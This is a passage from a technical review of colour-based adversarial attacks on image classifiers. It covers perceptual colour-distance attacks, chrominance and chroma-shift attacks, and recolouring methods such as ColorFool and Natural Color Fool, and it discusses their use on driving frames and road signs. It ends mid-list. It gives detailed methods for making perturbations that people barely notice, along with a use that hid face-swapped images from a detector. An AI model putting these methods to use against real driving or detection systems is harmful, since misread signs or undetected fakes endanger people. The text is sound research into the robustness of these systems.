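   L* = 116 f(Y/Yₙ) − 16
   a* = 500 (f(X/Xₙ) − f(Y/Yₙ))
   b* = 200 (f(Y/Yₙ) − f(Z/Zₙ))

L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The a* axis runs from green to red and the b* axis from blue to yellow, and both are zero for greys. The 1976 colour difference is the Euclidean distance between two colours:

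ΔE₇₆ = √((ΔL*)² + (Δa*)² + (Δb*)²)

The conversion depends on which colours the RGB values represent, and image collections rarely record that. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) assumes the sRGB screen standard with D65, a daylight white. Applying the formula to driving frames requires a similar assumption, and a viewer with a badly adjusted monitor will see different colours from those the calculation assumes.

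*Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Bassett, Graves and Reilly, 2020) illustrates how equal changes in RGB can produce unequal changes in perceived colour. It starts from pure blue, changes one channel at a time by 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 1, and gives CIELAB distances of 3.04, 17.23 and 76.94. Recalculation with the formulas above gives the first figure for adding red and the second for adding green. The third is harder to explain, since lowering blue by 0.2 gives only about 22. Even without it, the same RGB step produces a difference more than five times larger for green than for red.

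### What CIEDE2000 corrects

CIELAB is only roughly uniform. CIEDE2000, the current standard formula, starts from the same coordinates but measures differences in lightness (ΔL′), in chroma (ΔC′, the distance from grey) and in hue (ΔH′), and gives each its own scale:

ΔE₀₀ = √[(ΔL′/S_L)² + (ΔC′/S_C)² + (ΔH′/S_H)² + R_T (ΔC′/S_C)(ΔH′/S_H)]

S_L is smallest at medium lightness, so a lightness difference counts for less between two very dark or two very light colours. S_C grows with chroma, so a given chroma difference counts for less between two vivid reds than between two near-greys. S_H adjusts hue differences according to chroma and hue, and R_T corrects a distortion among the blues. The formula also stretches the a* axis by up to half near grey, where the 1976 formula understates red-green differences. In a driving frame, this stretch affects asphalt, concrete and cloud.

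Rony and colleagues give the usual interpretation of the colour difference. A difference below 1 is imperceptible, one from 1 to 2 is visible on close examination, one from 2 to 10 is visible at a glance, and above 10 the colours are simply different. These bands come without viewing conditions, but the CIE specifies reference conditions for the formula itself. An observer with normal colour vision compares two uniform patches that touch, each at least 4 degrees of visual angle across, on a mid-grey background under bright daylight-type illumination. The difference should also be small, up to about 5 units.

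Four degrees is about 134 pixels on the monitor described earlier, viewed from 60 cm. An attack applies the formula to single pixels, each about 0.03 degrees across and surrounded by pixels that have changed differently. The calculated difference may still be a reasonable guide for a stretch of sky that changes colour as a whole, but the formula was not calibrated for changes that vary from pixel to pixel.

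### Equal norms on a grey patch

Four changes, each applied to every pixel of a uniform mid-grey patch with all three values at 128, have almost identical L2 norms per pixel, but their colour differences vary.

| Change to each pixel | L2 norm, in levels | Change in L* | 1976 difference | CIEDE2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 12 to green | 12.0 | 3.4 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Add 12 to blue | 12.0 | 0.4 | 6.9 | 6.4 |
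| Add 12 to red | 12.0 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| Add 7 to all three | 12.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.6 |

The green tint differs from the original in perceived colour more than three times as much as the grey change does. People who saw each altered patch beside the original would notice even the grey change at a glance, though it would be by far the faintest. On a uniform surface, a tint can therefore be considerably easier to see than a grey change of equal norm.

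An L∞ limit has the same weakness. The common limit of 8 levels allows an attacker to add 8 to all three values, which gives a 1976 difference of 3.1. It also allows adding 8 to red and blue and subtracting 8 from green, which gives a purplish tint and a difference of 11.3. FGSM picks the sign for each channel separately and does nothing to avoid this tint.

### Two attacks built on CIEDE2000

In *Towards Large Yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations With Perceptual Color Distance*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) drop the assumption that a hidden perturbation must have a small RGB norm. They built two attacks that minimise the perceptual colour distance (PerC) without limiting how much the RGB values change.

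The first, PerC-C&W, modifies Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error instead of the worst perturbation within a budget. The attacker solves

minimise ‖ΔE₀₀(x, x + δ)‖₂ + λ · g(x + δ)

The first term, previously the size of δ in RGB, is now the total colour difference, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared CIEDE2000 values for each pixel. The second term, g, is a penalty that falls as the model's score for a wrong answer rises above its score for the right one. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the colour difference. If λ is too small, the image stays almost clean and the model remains correct, while too large a λ fools the model with more colour change than necessary. The right value differs from image to image, so the attacker has to run the optimisation several times with different weights.

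PerC-AL, where AL stands for alternating loss, does without the weight. It starts from the clean image and repeats the following steps:

1. Check whether the model already gives a wrong answer.
2. If it does not, take a step that increases the model's classification loss, ignoring colour.
3. If it does, take a step that reduces the total colour difference, ignoring the model.
4. Clip the values to the valid range and go back to the first step.

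At the end, the attacker keeps the image with the smallest colour difference among those that fooled the model. The search repeatedly crosses the boundary between right and wrong answers, and each crossing is a chance to remove unneeded colour change. The attacker still has to tune the lengths of the two kinds of step by hand, which Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, list as a drawback of the method.

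According to Zhao and colleagues, PerC-C&W produces larger RGB perturbations than the original attack without losing strength, and PerC-AL achieves the same more efficiently. They also report that both are more robust to image processing and transfer better to other models than attacks based on Lp norms. Adding the colour distance to methods that hide changes in image structure brought a further benefit.

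One would expect a larger RGB perturbation to transfer better, because the network receives RGB values and has no equivalent of CIELAB. The attacker makes a bigger change to the network's input and a smaller one to what people see, provided the colour formula accurately measures perceived difference.

### Errors in the code, and a stronger optimiser

PerC-AL produced surprisingly large colour differences in tests by Rony and colleagues, so they checked the CIEDE2000 implementation in its published code against the test values that accompany the formula. They found errors that made both the colour differences and the gradients wrong, which means the attack had been minimising something other than CIEDE2000. If the colour distances in the original results came from the same code, they are also unreliable. The success rates and RGB norms don't depend on the formula being correct, so the finding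 that PerC perturbations are larger in RGB still holds.

Rony and colleagues were testing a general method that can minimise any differentiable distance, including CIEDE2000, L1, L2 and LPIPS. For colour, it solves

minimise the total ΔE₀₀(x, x + δ) over δ, subject to DLR⁺ < 0

DLR⁺ takes the model's score for the right answer, subtracts its highest score for any other answer, and divides the difference by the gap between its highest and third-highest scores. It is negative exactly when the model is wrong. Because of the division, multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the result.

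The method handles this constraint with an augmented Lagrangian, a standard optimisation technique. As in PerC-C&W, a penalty pushes the image towards one the model gets wrong, but the penalty's weight adapts during a single run. It rises while the model is still right and falls once the model is wrong. The textbook version solves a full optimisation problem between weight updates, which is too slow for attacks. Rony and colleagues instead update the weight at every step. They smooth it with a moving average because it otherwise jumps to high values and makes the perturbation grow. They choose the first step to produce a set colour difference. The step size stays constant until the attack finds an image that fools the model, then shrinks towards a hundredth of its initial value while the attack refines that image.

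They compared this attack with PerC-AL and with a penalty attack of their own, based on the same principle as PerC-C&W. They tested the attacks on three versions of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the median total colour difference each attack needed.

| Training of the classifier | Penalty attack | PerC-AL, 1,000 steps | Augmented Lagrangian, 1,000 steps |
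|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.13 |
| Adversarial, L2 | 1.64 | 6.07 | 1.34 |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 2.05 | 6.12 | 1.46 |

All three attacks fooled the classifiers at least 99.9 per cent of the time. None had a limit on the colour difference, so each could keep changing the image until it succeeded. The size of the colour difference is therefore more informative than the success rate. PerC-AL needed about eight times as much colour difference as the augmented Lagrangian attack on the standard classifier and more than four times as much on the hardened ones.

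On the two hardened classifiers, PerC-AL also did slightly worse with 1,000 steps than with 100, where its medians were 5.87 and 5.82. Extra steps should help an attack that keeps the best image it has found. Wrong gradients would explain the result, because the extra steps would then improve a different quantity from the one in the table. The comparison therefore probably reflects the faulty code more than the idea of alternating between two losses, and it is not a fair test of that idea.

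These numbers are useful only for ranking the attacks against one another. They are accumulated over the whole image, whereas the usual scale applies to a single pair of colours, so we cannot use that scale to conclude that 0.13 is invisible and 6.07 visible at a glance.

The table shows that adversarial training with an Lp norm also makes colour-based attacks harder. The augmented Lagrangian attack needed about ten times as much colour difference on the hardened classifiers. If colour difference is also capped, some of these attacks will fail, and Nafi and colleagues describe lower success rates against hardened models as a common weakness of attacks that optimise perceptual measures. Their own method, DASH, blends the outputs of ten existing norm-based attacks and learns weights that both fool the model and keep SSIM high. On one hardened classifier of small photographs, it succeeded 99.77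 per cent of the time with an SSIM of 0.94, against 79.14 per cent and 0.83 for a recent perceptual attack called AdvAD. DASH has an advantage on SSIM because it optimises that measure directly, but the result suggests that an attacker can trade visibility against success without a colour formula, at least when visibility is measured by SSIM.

### A cheaper limit in CIELAB

CIEDE2000 is awkward to optimise because it is not a straight-line distance in any colour space. Bassett and colleagues went back to the 1976 formula for this reason. Their colour-aware attack converts the image to CIELAB and limits how far each pixel may move there:

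ΔE₇₆ ≤ α for every pixel

As with FGSM, one gradient is enough for an approximate solution. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a pixel's three CIELAB coordinates, the attacker adds α · g/‖g‖ to those coordinates and converts the result back to RGB. This moves the pixel a distance α in CIELAB, in the direction that increases the loss fastest. FGSM instead moves the pixel to a corner of a small cube in RGB, regardless of how the colour looks.

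The colour conversion adds little computing time. Ten steps of the colour-aware attack took 1.81 seconds on a CPU and 0.35 seconds on a GPU, compared with 1.71 and 0.29 seconds for FGSM. Both attacks fooled the Inception v3 classifier on all 100 ImageNet photographs tested, whether the aim was any error or one particular wrong label.

Like FGSM, this attack doesn't use the size of the gradient, so it changes the sky as much as everything else. An edge-aware version replaces α with αw, where w comes from an edge detector and ranges from 0 in smooth areas to 1 on strong edges. When Bassett and colleagues attacked a photograph of a submarine, they found that every method except the one combining colour and edges left visible traces in the sky near the waterline. The combined perturbation had almost the same L2 norm as FGSM's (3.77 against 3.82) but a much smaller L1 norm (987 against 1,558),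 because it made larger changes in fewer places. It fooled the classifier 91 per cent of the time. Driving images contain large areas of road and sky, so the edge weighting may well matter more for them than the choice of colour space.

Bassett and colleagues used Neural Image Assessment (NIMA), a network that predicts how people would rate the quality of an image, and found that the combined attack altered its ratings least. They did not ask people whether they could see the changes. NIMA rates each image without the original, so the result bears on whether a change is inconspicuous, not whether the changed image is indistinguishable from the original.

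They conclude that a simple constraint guarantees a small perceived colour change, but this is true only if α is small. In a further experiment, with α set to 10 and 15 steps, they used the combined attack to hide face-swapped images from a detector, whose average precision fell from 0.982 to 0.37. One such step can move a pixel on a strong edge by 10 units, the top of the band that people notice at a glance. If the result still looked clean, the edges rather than the colour limit hid the change.

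Designers of physical attacks on road signs have also used CIELAB. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes patches for the edges of traffic signs. It averages the CIELAB values over the patch and over a ring of background around it, and limits the distance between the two averages. The aim is an inconspicuous patch, so the method compares the patch with its surroundings instead of comparing the altered sign with the original. However, averaging can hide strong contrast within the patch. A patch of stripes with lightness 20 and 80 has an average lightness of 50, so on a background of lightness 50 it would pass with a colour difference of zero.

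The paper's argument for CIELAB also includes a mistaken example. The paper compares two reds, (255, 0, 0) and (200, 0, 0), with a dark red and an olive, (128, 0, 0) and (128, 128, 0), and claims that the less similar pair is closer in RGB. The RGB distances are 55 and 128, so RGB ranks the pairs correctly. The general point still holds, as the grey patch shows.

### What a sum over pixels leaves out

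The main objection to all these methods is that a colour-difference formula compares two single colours, while a person looks at a whole picture. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning a Deep Color Difference Metric for Photographic Images*, start from the observation in vision science that the brain does not process colour separately from form. An attack that adds up CIEDE2000 differences pixel by pixel does not take form into account.

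Like an L2 limit, a limit on this total lets an attacker replace a faint change across the whole image with a conspicuous block. Changing every pixel of a 1,920 by 1,080 frame by 0.5 units of CIEDE2000, a difference usually considered imperceptible, gives a total of 0.5 × √2,073,600 = 720. Changing every pixel in a 36 by 36 square by 20 units gives the same total. A limit on each pixel, like the one Bassett and colleagues use, at least rules out the block.

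Conversely, a change that nobody notices can have a high total colour difference. The one-pixel shift discussed earlier produces a difference of about 62 units where asphalt meets a lane marking, far above the range the scale describes. Chen and colleagues trained a metric that tolerates small shifts of this kind. It passes each photograph through a multi-scale network and takes the Euclidean distance between the outputs, fitted to human judgements of photographs. But they designed it for pairs that differ mainly in colour appearance, such as the same scene from two cameras, and adversarial perturbations differ from such changes. An attacker who minimised the metric could also exploit the network's own errors.

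The coarseness of a pattern can even reverse which of two changes is easier to see. In the grey-patch example, adding 12 to blue gives a CIEDE2000 difference of 6.4, and adding 7 to all three channels gives 2.6. Spread over a whole wall, the blue tint is probably easier to see, as the formula predicts. If the attacker instead adds or subtracts these amounts at random from pixel to pixel, the blue grain still has more than twice the colour difference of the grey grain. But the grey grain is likely to be more visible, because it changes lightness by about 2.7 units, compared with only 0.4 for the blue grain, and the eye is poor at seeing fine colour patterns. CIEDE2000 assigns the same difference to blue grain as to an even blue tint, so minimising it does not steer an attack towards the fine colour changes that people see worst.

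## Moving the change into chrominance

An attacker who works in chrominance keeps the brightness of each pixel the same and changes only its colour, in a pattern too fine for people to make out. The tints can therefore be stronger than those used by an attacker who limits the colour difference, who tries to keep every tint faint.

### Separating brightness from colour

JPEG files and most digital video store colours as YCbCr instead of RGB. Y, called luma, is a greyscale version of the image. Cb rises as a pixel gets bluer, and Cr rises as it gets redder. For values from 0 to 255, the version used in JPEG files is

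Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B
Cb = 128 − 0.1687R − 0.3313G + 0.5B
Cr = 128 + 0.5R − 0.4187G − 0.0813B

and the conversion back to RGB is

R = Y + 1.402(Cr − 128)
G = Y − 0.3441(Cb − 128) − 0.7141(Cr − 128)
B = Y + 1.772(Cb − 128)

The weights for Cb add up to zero, and so do the weights for Cr. Every grey therefore has Cb and Cr values of 128, and adding the same amount to R, G and B changes only Y.

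A chrominance change can be hidden if it varies finely across the image, but not if it covers a broad patch. Raising Cb by 8 on a mid-grey pixel adds about 14 levels of blue and removes about 3 of green. Across a whole grey wall, this gives a 1976 colour difference of nearly 10 units, which people notice at a glance, even though the lightness changes by only a third of a unit. If the attacker instead raises Cb in one pixel and lowers it in the next, each pixel is about as far from grey as before, but the pattern has about 17 cycles per degree on the monitor described earlier, and people can hardly see weak colour contrasts that fine.

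Keeping Y fixed does not keep luminance perfectly fixed, because the formula uses coded pixel values, which are not proportional to light. On mid-grey, stripes that alternate between 8 levels of Cr above neutral and 8 below have a luminance contrast of about 2.9 per cent, and the same stripes in Cb have about 1.6 per cent. Both are small compared with the 13 per cent for grey stripes of 8 levels, but the Cr contrast is above the threshold of about 2 per cent for the most visible stripes. People could probably detect coarse stripes in Cr by their brightness alone.

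### The chroma-shift attack

Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, describe an attack that adds no noise. They adapted an earlier method, stAdv, which fools a network by moving pixels small distances in varying directions. stAdv can visibly distort shapes, so they moved only the colours. They used YUV, the analogue counterpart of YCbCr, and the attack works as follows:

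1. Convert the image to YUV and set the Y channel aside.
2. Give every pixel (i, j) a displacement (Δi, Δj). Together, the displacements form a flow field.
3. Give each pixel the U and V values found at (i + Δi, j + Δj) in the original. This position usually falls between pixels, so the new value is a weighted mixture of the four nearest.
4. Combine the new U and V with the old Y, convert the result to RGB and run the model on it.
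5. Calculate how each displacement affects the loss, adjust the flow field to bring the model closer to a wrong answer, and repeat.

If c is a colour channel, the mixture in step 3 is

c′(i, j) = Σ c(p, q) · (1 − |p − i − Δi|) · (1 − |q − j − Δj|)

where the sum covers the four pixels (p, q) around the new position. Suppose a red pixel with a Cr of 200 has a grey pixel with a Cr of 128 on its right. A displacement of a quarter of a pixel to the right gives the red pixel a Cr of 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 128 = 182, a drop of 18 levels. In the middle of an evenly coloured surface, the same displacement changes nothing, since the neighbours all have the same colour. The perturbation therefore gathers at colour edges without any explicit rule to put it there.

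The attack has no norm limit and omits the smoothness term that stAdv uses to make neighbouring pixels move together. A restricted version, called subpixel, passes the displacements through a hyperbolic tangent to keep each one below one pixel in either direction.

Aydin and colleagues attacked two classifiers, one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, and one on ImageNet. Lower LPIPS values mean a smaller perceptual distance from the original image.

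| Attack | CIFAR-10, success | CIFAR-10, LPIPS | ImageNet, success | ImageNet, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chroma-shift, subpixel | 88.8% | 0.006 | 86.8% | 0.008 |
| Chroma-shift, unrestricted | 98.1% | 0.009 | 96.1% | 0.009 |
| stAdv | 97.3% | 0.021 | 98.8% | 0.021 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 0.006 | 100% | 0.013 |

These success rates overstate how well the chroma-shift attack works, because the test excluded images with little colour (1,467 of 10,000 in CIFAR-10 and 97 of 1,000 in the ImageNet set). The two halves of the table are also not directly comparable, because one required a particular wrong label and the other counted any error. The paper is inconsistent about which half is which.

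Chroma-shift clearly improves on stAdv in LPIPS, but compares less favourably with Carlini and Wagner's attack. On CIFAR-10, their attack always succeeded and matched the subpixel version in both LPIPS and DISTS. The paper's text gives a lower DISTS for chroma-shift, 0.009, but its table lists 0.019 for both attacks. On the larger photographs, chroma-shift had a lower LPIPS than Carlini and Wagner's attack.

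Adversarial training gave only partial protection. The unrestricted version of the attack fooled three classifiers trained this way 67 to 95 per cent of the time, about as often as Carlini and Wagner's attack and considerably more often than stAdv.

### The human study

Aydin and colleagues also showed 77 people pairs of images made from ten photographs and asked, with no time limit, whether the two images were the same or one was slightly distorted. Each pair contained the original and either an identical copy, a stAdv version or a subpixel chroma-shift version. Participants answered "the same" for 87.01 per cent of the identical pairs, 77.53 per cent of the chroma-shift pairs and 50.51 per cent of the stAdv pairs.

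The chroma-shift images were therefore hard to tell from the originals, but not indistinguishable. Participants reported a distortion in about 22 per cent of the chroma-shift pairs, compared with 13 per cent of the identical ones. At these rates, in a test with equal numbers of both, participants would answer correctly about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. For stAdv, they would answer correctly 68 per cent of the time.

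The paper reports 1,860 answers, although 77 people judging 30 pairs each would give 2,310. The percentages fit 770 answers for each type of pair, so the reported total is probably wrong. The lack of any stated screen size or viewing distance is a bigger weakness, because an attack that depends on fine colour patterns could do much worse if people sat closer or enlarged the images. Ten photographs are also too few to show how the result varies with the scene.

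### The extension to CIELAB

*Adversarial Image Generation by Spatial Transformation in Perceptual Colorspaces* (Aydin and Temizel, 2023) applies the same kind of flow field to either Cb and Cr or the a* and b* channels of CIELAB. CIELAB lightness is based on luminance, so keeping it fixed avoids the small brightness changes that a fixed Y allows.

The attacks used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, this time including the colourless ones, and aimed for a particular wrong label. Aydin and Temizel measured success at two levels of confidence. At the lower level, the target label only had to get the highest score. At the higher level, its score had to be at least 10 above every other label's, which means the network gave it at least 22,000 times the probability of any other label.

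| Channels moved | Highest score | Lead of 10 | Highest score, subpixel | Lead of 10, subpixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Cb and Cr | 95.0% | 83.8% | 86.1% | 47.0% |
| a* and b* | 95.7% | 87.3% | 89.2% | 53.2% |

At the higher level, without the subpixel restriction, the average LPIPS was 0.327 for RGB, 0.019 for Cb and Cr, and 0.022 for a* and b*. Part of the gap arises because Aydin and Temizel ran the RGB attack without stAdv's smoothness term. In the 2021 tests, stAdv had an LPIPS of only 0.021. CIELAB had a slightly higher success rate than YCbCr but did not reduce perceptual distance.

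Many of the attack's failures were on images with little colour to change. About 3.2 per cent of the photographs were greyscale, so the attack could not alter them, and it also worked poorly on photographs in a single colour.

Even successful attacks could leave visible marks, because a new colour combined with the old brightness may fall outside the RGB range. Aydin and Temizel saw this especially at borders between red and grey. The same could happen on a traffic sign where a red ring with RGB values of (200, 30, 40) meets a pale field of (230, 230, 230). If a flow of half a pixel gives a pale pixel the average chrominance of the two, converting back to RGB produces a red value of 289. Clipping this to 255 lowers the pixel's luma by about 10 levels, which darkens the edge of the sign even though the attack was meant to leave brightness unchanged.

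### What hiding in chrominance costs

Ordinary attacks tend to change luma more than chrominance. Pestana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Perturbations Prevail in the Y-Channel of the YCbCr Color Space*, found that perturbations computed in RGB are concentrated in luma.

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Matters*, trace this to the signs of the gradients. FGSM changes R, G and B by ε each, up or down. If the three signs were independent, the variance of the change would be nearly the same in each channel:

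- Y: (0.299² + 0.587² + 0.114²)ε² ≈ 0.45ε²
- Cb: (0.1687² + 0.3313² + 0.5²)ε² ≈ 0.39ε²
- Cr: (0.5² + 0.4187² + 0.0813²)ε² ≈ 0.43ε²

But when the signs agree, Y changes by the full ε while Cb and Cr stay the same. Wang and colleagues studied networks that detect computer-generated faces and found correlations of about 0.45 between the signs. The variance in Y was about three times the variance in Cb or Cr.

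The concentration in luma suggests that networks rely more on brightness than on colour, but it does not show how well an attack would do without luma. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Centralized Perturbation*, computing perturbations on one ImageNet classifier and trying them on others. Their method splits each YCbCr channel into frequency components and discards some of them from the perturbation. They kept a third of all components throughout and varied how many came from each channel. The attack fooled the unseen models more often when more components came from Y, and its success fell at a similar rate whether they were shifted to Cb or Cr. They attribute this to luma containing more of the structure that different networks learn in common.

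How much effectiveness an attack loses by changing only chrominance depends on what the attacker knows about the model. With full access, changing only Cb and Cr still succeeded on 95 per cent of the photographs. The loss grows when the attacker demands high confidence or small displacements, and it is probably greatest when the perturbation has to transfer to an unknown model. Lower visibility can make up for some of this loss, though perhaps not all of it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense based on JPEG Coefficients* measures efficiency as success relative to perceived distance, and attributes the efficiency of its own attacks to limiting the change to luma.

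### The opposite advice

Ho and Wookey (2020), in *The Human Visual System and Adversarial AI*, first tried keeping luma constant but ended up recommending nearly constant chroma. When they converted FGSM's perturbation to YUV and set the Y part to zero, the attack generally failed to fool their classifier. They suspect that converting between colour spaces scrambled the perturbation. A simpler explanation is that removing Y discarded the largest part of the perturbation, and a one-step attack cannot compensate for that loss, whereas Chroma-shift optimises the colour change over many steps.

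They then changed only pixels whose R, G and B gradients had mixed signs. The resulting coloured speckles, which they call "rainbow snow", looked worse than ordinary FGSM.

Ho and Wookey's final attack changes a pixel only if it meets two conditions. The pixel must lie in a busy area, where it differs from both the average of its upper and lower neighbours and the average of its left and right neighbours. Its gradients for R, G and B must also have the same sign, so that the three values rise or fall together and the pixel gets lighter or darker but keeps roughly the same colour. They argue that such pixels blend in because their colours stay within the picture's existing palette.

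Their evidence is thin. They attacked 100 CIFAR-10 images and judged the results themselves. Most of the ordinary FGSM images already looked unchanged to them. Of the few that looked changed, their method improved some and made others worse, particularly those with few busy areas to hide the change in.

Aksoy and Temizel (2019), in *Attack Type Agnostic Perceptual Enhancement of Adversarial Images*, also recommend less colour noise. They scale down the U and V parts of a perturbation, fade it towards the edges of the image, and strengthen the attack until it works again, which puts more of the change into Y. The L2 norm fell by 22 per cent on average. In the best case it fell by 41 per cent, but 26 per cent came from the fading alone. Aydin and Temizel later describe this work as attacking chrominance and suppressing luminance noise, but it does the opposite.

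Magnification may explain much of the disagreement. People usually enlarge images as small as CIFAR-10's before judging them by eye. Enlarging an image tenfold lowers its finest colour pattern from 17 to 1.7 cycles per degree, where people see colour much better. Ho and Wookey may well have seen coarse coloured squares instead of fine grain.

Their advice makes most sense for enlarged images and for textured areas such as gravel or leaves, which can mask changes in brightness. It also suits grey scenes viewed without the original for comparison, because coloured specks on asphalt look odd, while grey ones could be mistaken for camera noise. Chrominance is the better choice for colourful images at normal size, provided the fine colour detail reaches the model intact.

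### Chroma subsampling

Compression often removes that detail. In the 4:2:0 format, common in video and JPEG files, an encoder stores Y for every pixel but only one Cb and one Cr value for each block of 2 by 2 pixels, typically the average over the four pixels. Each block then takes 6 numbers instead of 12, and viewers rarely notice the difference.

Take a grey block in which all four pixels have a Cb of 128. An attacker could add and subtract 8 in a chequered pattern, or add 8 everywhere:

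| Change to Cb | Top row | Bottom row | Stored average | Change after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chequered | 136, 120 | 120, 136 | 128 | None |
| Uniform | 136, 136 | 136, 136 | 136 | +8 in all four pixels |

Both perturbations change every Cb value by 8, so they have the same norm in that channel, but the encoder completely erases the chequered one and keeps the uniform one. Compression therefore first removes the fine colour patterns that are hardest to see and leaves the broad tints that people see best.

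A slightly coarser pattern of stripes two pixels wide passes through unchanged if the stripes line up with the blocks, but disappears if they are one pixel out of line. Some encoders keep the value of one pixel instead of averaging, which would turn the chequered pattern into a uniform tint. JPEG discards more colour detail in a later step.

Subsampling affects a perturbation only if it happens after the attacker's change. A researcher who alters decoded images and feeds them straight to a model will not see its effect. If the attacker changes the picture before the camera system compresses it, or the researcher saves the altered frame as a 4:2:0 JPEG, the perturbation may lose much of its fine colour detail before it reaches the model.

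Subsampling before the attack can also weaken it, because neighbouring pixels are left with similar chrominance, so a small displacement has little effect. Aydin and Temizel think this is why the success rate of their high-confidence Cb and Cr attack fell from 83.8 to 47.0 per cent under the subpixel restriction, since most of their photographs were already JPEGs. They suggest chroma subsampling as a defence but did not test it. An attacker who expected it could include the averaging in the optimisation, but the pattern would be coarser and more visible.

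Converting the input to greyscale would remove nearly all of a chrominance perturbation, but Aydin and colleagues found that doing so lowered accuracy on their ImageNet photographs from 92.6 to 79.5 per cent. A model trained on greyscale images would probably lose less accuracy. Discarding colour would also make traffic lights and brake lights harder to recognise.

### Chrominance in driving images

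There seems to be no published test of a chrominance-only attack on driving images, traffic signs or driving agents, although a limited search could have missed one. The ImageNet results may not carry over, because much of a driving frame is asphalt, concrete and overcast sky, which are nearly grey and leave a chroma-shift attack little colour to move. Signs, brake lights and painted cars have more colour, but they usually fill a small part of the frame. An attacker could add colour to the road instead, but that would give up chroma-shift's main advantage, which is that it leaves evenly coloured surfaces unchanged.

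## Recolouring objects so that they still look natural

Most of the attacks described so far are meant to produce an image that is indistinguishable from the original. A recolouring attack only has to produce an inconspicuous one, so the attacker may turn a red car blue as long as the blue car looks natural on its own.

Researchers often use "imperceptible" both for changes people cannot see and for changes that look natural. *Natural Color Fool* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) requires only that the altered image look natural, yet it describes perturbations that may be very large in RGB as human-imperceptible. *IDATA* (2026) still credits attacks that produce plausible images with better imperceptibility. *ColorFool* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) is clearer, calling a change unnoticeable if objects keep their shapes and positions and the colours look natural.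 *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) judges the altered image without the original beside it and adds that people must still give it the same label, the condition that causes most of the problems for driving images.

Neither a norm nor a colour difference works as a limit for recolouring objects naturally. Repainting a car from red, with RGB values of (180, 30, 35), to blue, with (30, 60, 160), changes one value by 150 levels and gives a 1976 colour difference of about 100 units, ten times the threshold for calling two colours simply different. A limit loose enough to allow this natural change would also allow unnatural ones, such as turning a face green.

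### One shift for the whole image

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, started from the observation that people name objects by shape more than by colour, and argued that a classifier should do the same. They convert the image to HSV, which describes each pixel by its hue (position on the colour wheel), its saturation (colourfulness) and its value (the largest of R, G and B). All three run from 0 to 1. Every pixel then gets the same two shifts:

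H′ = (H + δ_H) mod 1
S′ = S + δ_S, clipped to between 0 and 1
V′ = V

The attacker tries up to 1,000 random shifts in hue and saturation, stopping when the classifier errs. The hue shift can take any value on every attempt, but the range for the saturation shift starts at zero and widens with each attempt, because large saturation shifts look less natural. The attacker needs only the classifier's predictions to run this search.

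On CIFAR-10, the attack cut a standard classifier's accuracy from 93.6 to 5.7 per cent, and the first attempt succeeded on more than 14 per cent of images. Adversarial training against small perturbations hardly helped, as accuracy still fell from 87.3 to 8.4 per cent. Training on colour-shifted images kept accuracy under attack at 69.1 per cent. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) describes a later version that limits the hue shift to a chosen interval and uses gradients to search that interval.

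Hosseini and Poovendran call the results natural-looking but did not test this with other viewers. Keeping the HSV value fixed does not keep brightness fixed, since pure yellow and pure blue both have a value of 1, while their luminance is 93 and 7 per cent of white's. In driving frames, raising saturation can also make camera noise visible. Two neighbouring pixels of grey asphalt might be (120, 122, 120) and (122, 120, 120), a difference that nobody sees. Raising saturation by 0.3 turns them into (83, 122, 83) and (122, 83, 83), so the road becomes mottled with red and green.

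### ColorFool's protected regions

If the whole image gets the same colour shift, a wall may still look natural while a face turns purple. ColorFool therefore uses a segmentation network to divide the image into regions, and treats four kinds as sensitive: people, vegetation, sky and water. It changes colours in CIELAB without changing lightness, and leaves people's colours as they are. Vegetation must end up on the green side of a* and the yellow side of b*, and sky and water on the green side of a* and the blue side of b*. All other regions can take any a* and b* values. The attacker again tries random shifts, small ones first, until the classifier makes a mistake.

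The permitted ranges are wide enough for an overcast sky to turn vivid green. A red sunset always shifts away from red.

Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues made ImageNet attack images against the classifier ResNet-50, then tested them on ResNet-18 and AlexNet. ColorFool changed ResNet-50's classification of 91.7 per cent of images, ResNet-18's of 34.8 per cent and AlexNet's of 59.2 per cent. The figures for an iterative version of FGSM were 87.3, 12.3 and 8.7 per cent. The whole-image shift transferred better than either, at 54.0 per cent on ResNet-18 and 76.9 per cent on AlexNet. The researchers attribute this to its large changes in regions that ColorFool protects.

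Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues support their claim of naturalness with sample images and scores from NIMA, the image-rating network. The clean photographs scored 5.23 and the ColorFool images 5.24. But a version of ColorFool without the protected regions also scored 5.24, even though they say this version produces unrealistic colours. The scores therefore cannot show that the protected regions make the colours natural. *Semantic Color Naturalness Breaker* (2026) uses a more direct measure, which compares colours with those usual for the content and needs no original image, but the measure is meant for judging artificially coloured greyscale photographs.

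### Natural Color Fool, step by step

Yuan and colleagues object that ColorFool relies on its designers' intuition about which regions are sensitive. Natural Color Fool (NCF) replaces that intuition with a library. They took 150 classes of object from ADE20K, a collection of labelled photographs, sorted the examples of each class into 20 groups by colour, and stored the colour distribution of one example per group. The attack then runs as follows:

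1. Segment the image and measure the share of its area that each class covers.
2. Draw one stored distribution at random for each class, and average them, weighted by area, into a single target distribution.
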